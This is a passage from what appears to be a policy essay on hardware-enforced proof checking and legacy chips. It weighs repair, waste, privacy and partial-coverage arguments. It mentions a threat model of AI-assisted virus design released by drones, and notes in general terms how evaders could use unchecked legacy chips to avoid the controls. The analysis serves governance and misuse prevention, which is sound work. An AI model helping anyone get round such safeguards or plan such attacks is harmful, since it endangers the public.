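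Strict rules on old chips would make many lawful repairs harder. If a government destroyed the discontinued chips that hospitals, railways and factories keep in reserve, owners would have to scrap otherwise working machines for lack of a one-dollar part. Regulators might then have to protect the stock of legacy chips, as the EPA now protects the stock of halon. Exemptions for repair would avoid these losses, but they would also preserve a legal trade in unchecked chips that evaders could buy from.

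Expiry dates would create more waste. Under the middle lifetimes assumed for the installed base, a ten-year limit without renewal would disable a typical appliance two years early, industrial equipment five years early and a vehicle six years early. Renewable licences would prevent these early shutdowns only as long as the issuing authority kept operating.

Recycling policy conflicts with efforts to prevent evasion, because clear markings, public documentation and unlocked memory make a discarded chip easier for both repairers and evaders to reuse. Ansari wants international waste rules to require repairable products, because controls on shipments don't make equipment last longer. Shredding all discarded electronics would remove a small source of legacy chips, but it would also destroy parts that could have been used instead of new ones.

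Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large computing projects partly to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. A system for microcontrollers could not be limited in the same way, because the chips are in bedrooms, cars and medical implants. Licence renewals could show when a device was in use, and origin records could link it to its buyer. Registering synthesisers and large drones would reveal much less about people's ordinary lives.

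### The dispute over partial coverage

Supporters of proof-checking hardware can reply that a rule needn't cover everything to be worthwhile. If all machines on open sale check proofs, anyone who wants an unchecked one has to build it or modify an existing machine. The chips cost almost nothing, but the work takes skill and time, and each purchase or helper makes discovery more likely. Petrie similarly wants his off-switch to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more accelerators, and accepts that a skilled attacker might unlock a few.

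Several partial checks together can also stop more plots than any one of them alone. Tegmark and Omohundro describe terrorists who use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. They want a check at every stage. If four independent checks each stopped half of such plots, only one in 16 would get through. But the checks would not be fully independent, because legacy chips from the same box could control both an unchecked synthesiser and an unchecked drone. Capable AI could also reduce the skill needed to build such machines, which would weaken the argument about cost when the danger was greatest.

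Critics reply that this is an argument for ordinary risk reduction, whereas the original proposal was meant to provide a guarantee. People could still use legacy chips to avoid proof checking, even if rules made that harder.

How much this matters depends on the type of harm. If a rule brought 99 per cent of new drones, robots and instruments under control, about 100,000 unchecked machines would still appear each year. For attacks whose damage grows with the number of drones, a 99 per cent reduction would be a great success. But a contagious virus can spread from a single laboratory, so the same reduction would leave far too many machines unchecked. Protection against such a virus would have to come mostly from limits on dangerous materials and services.
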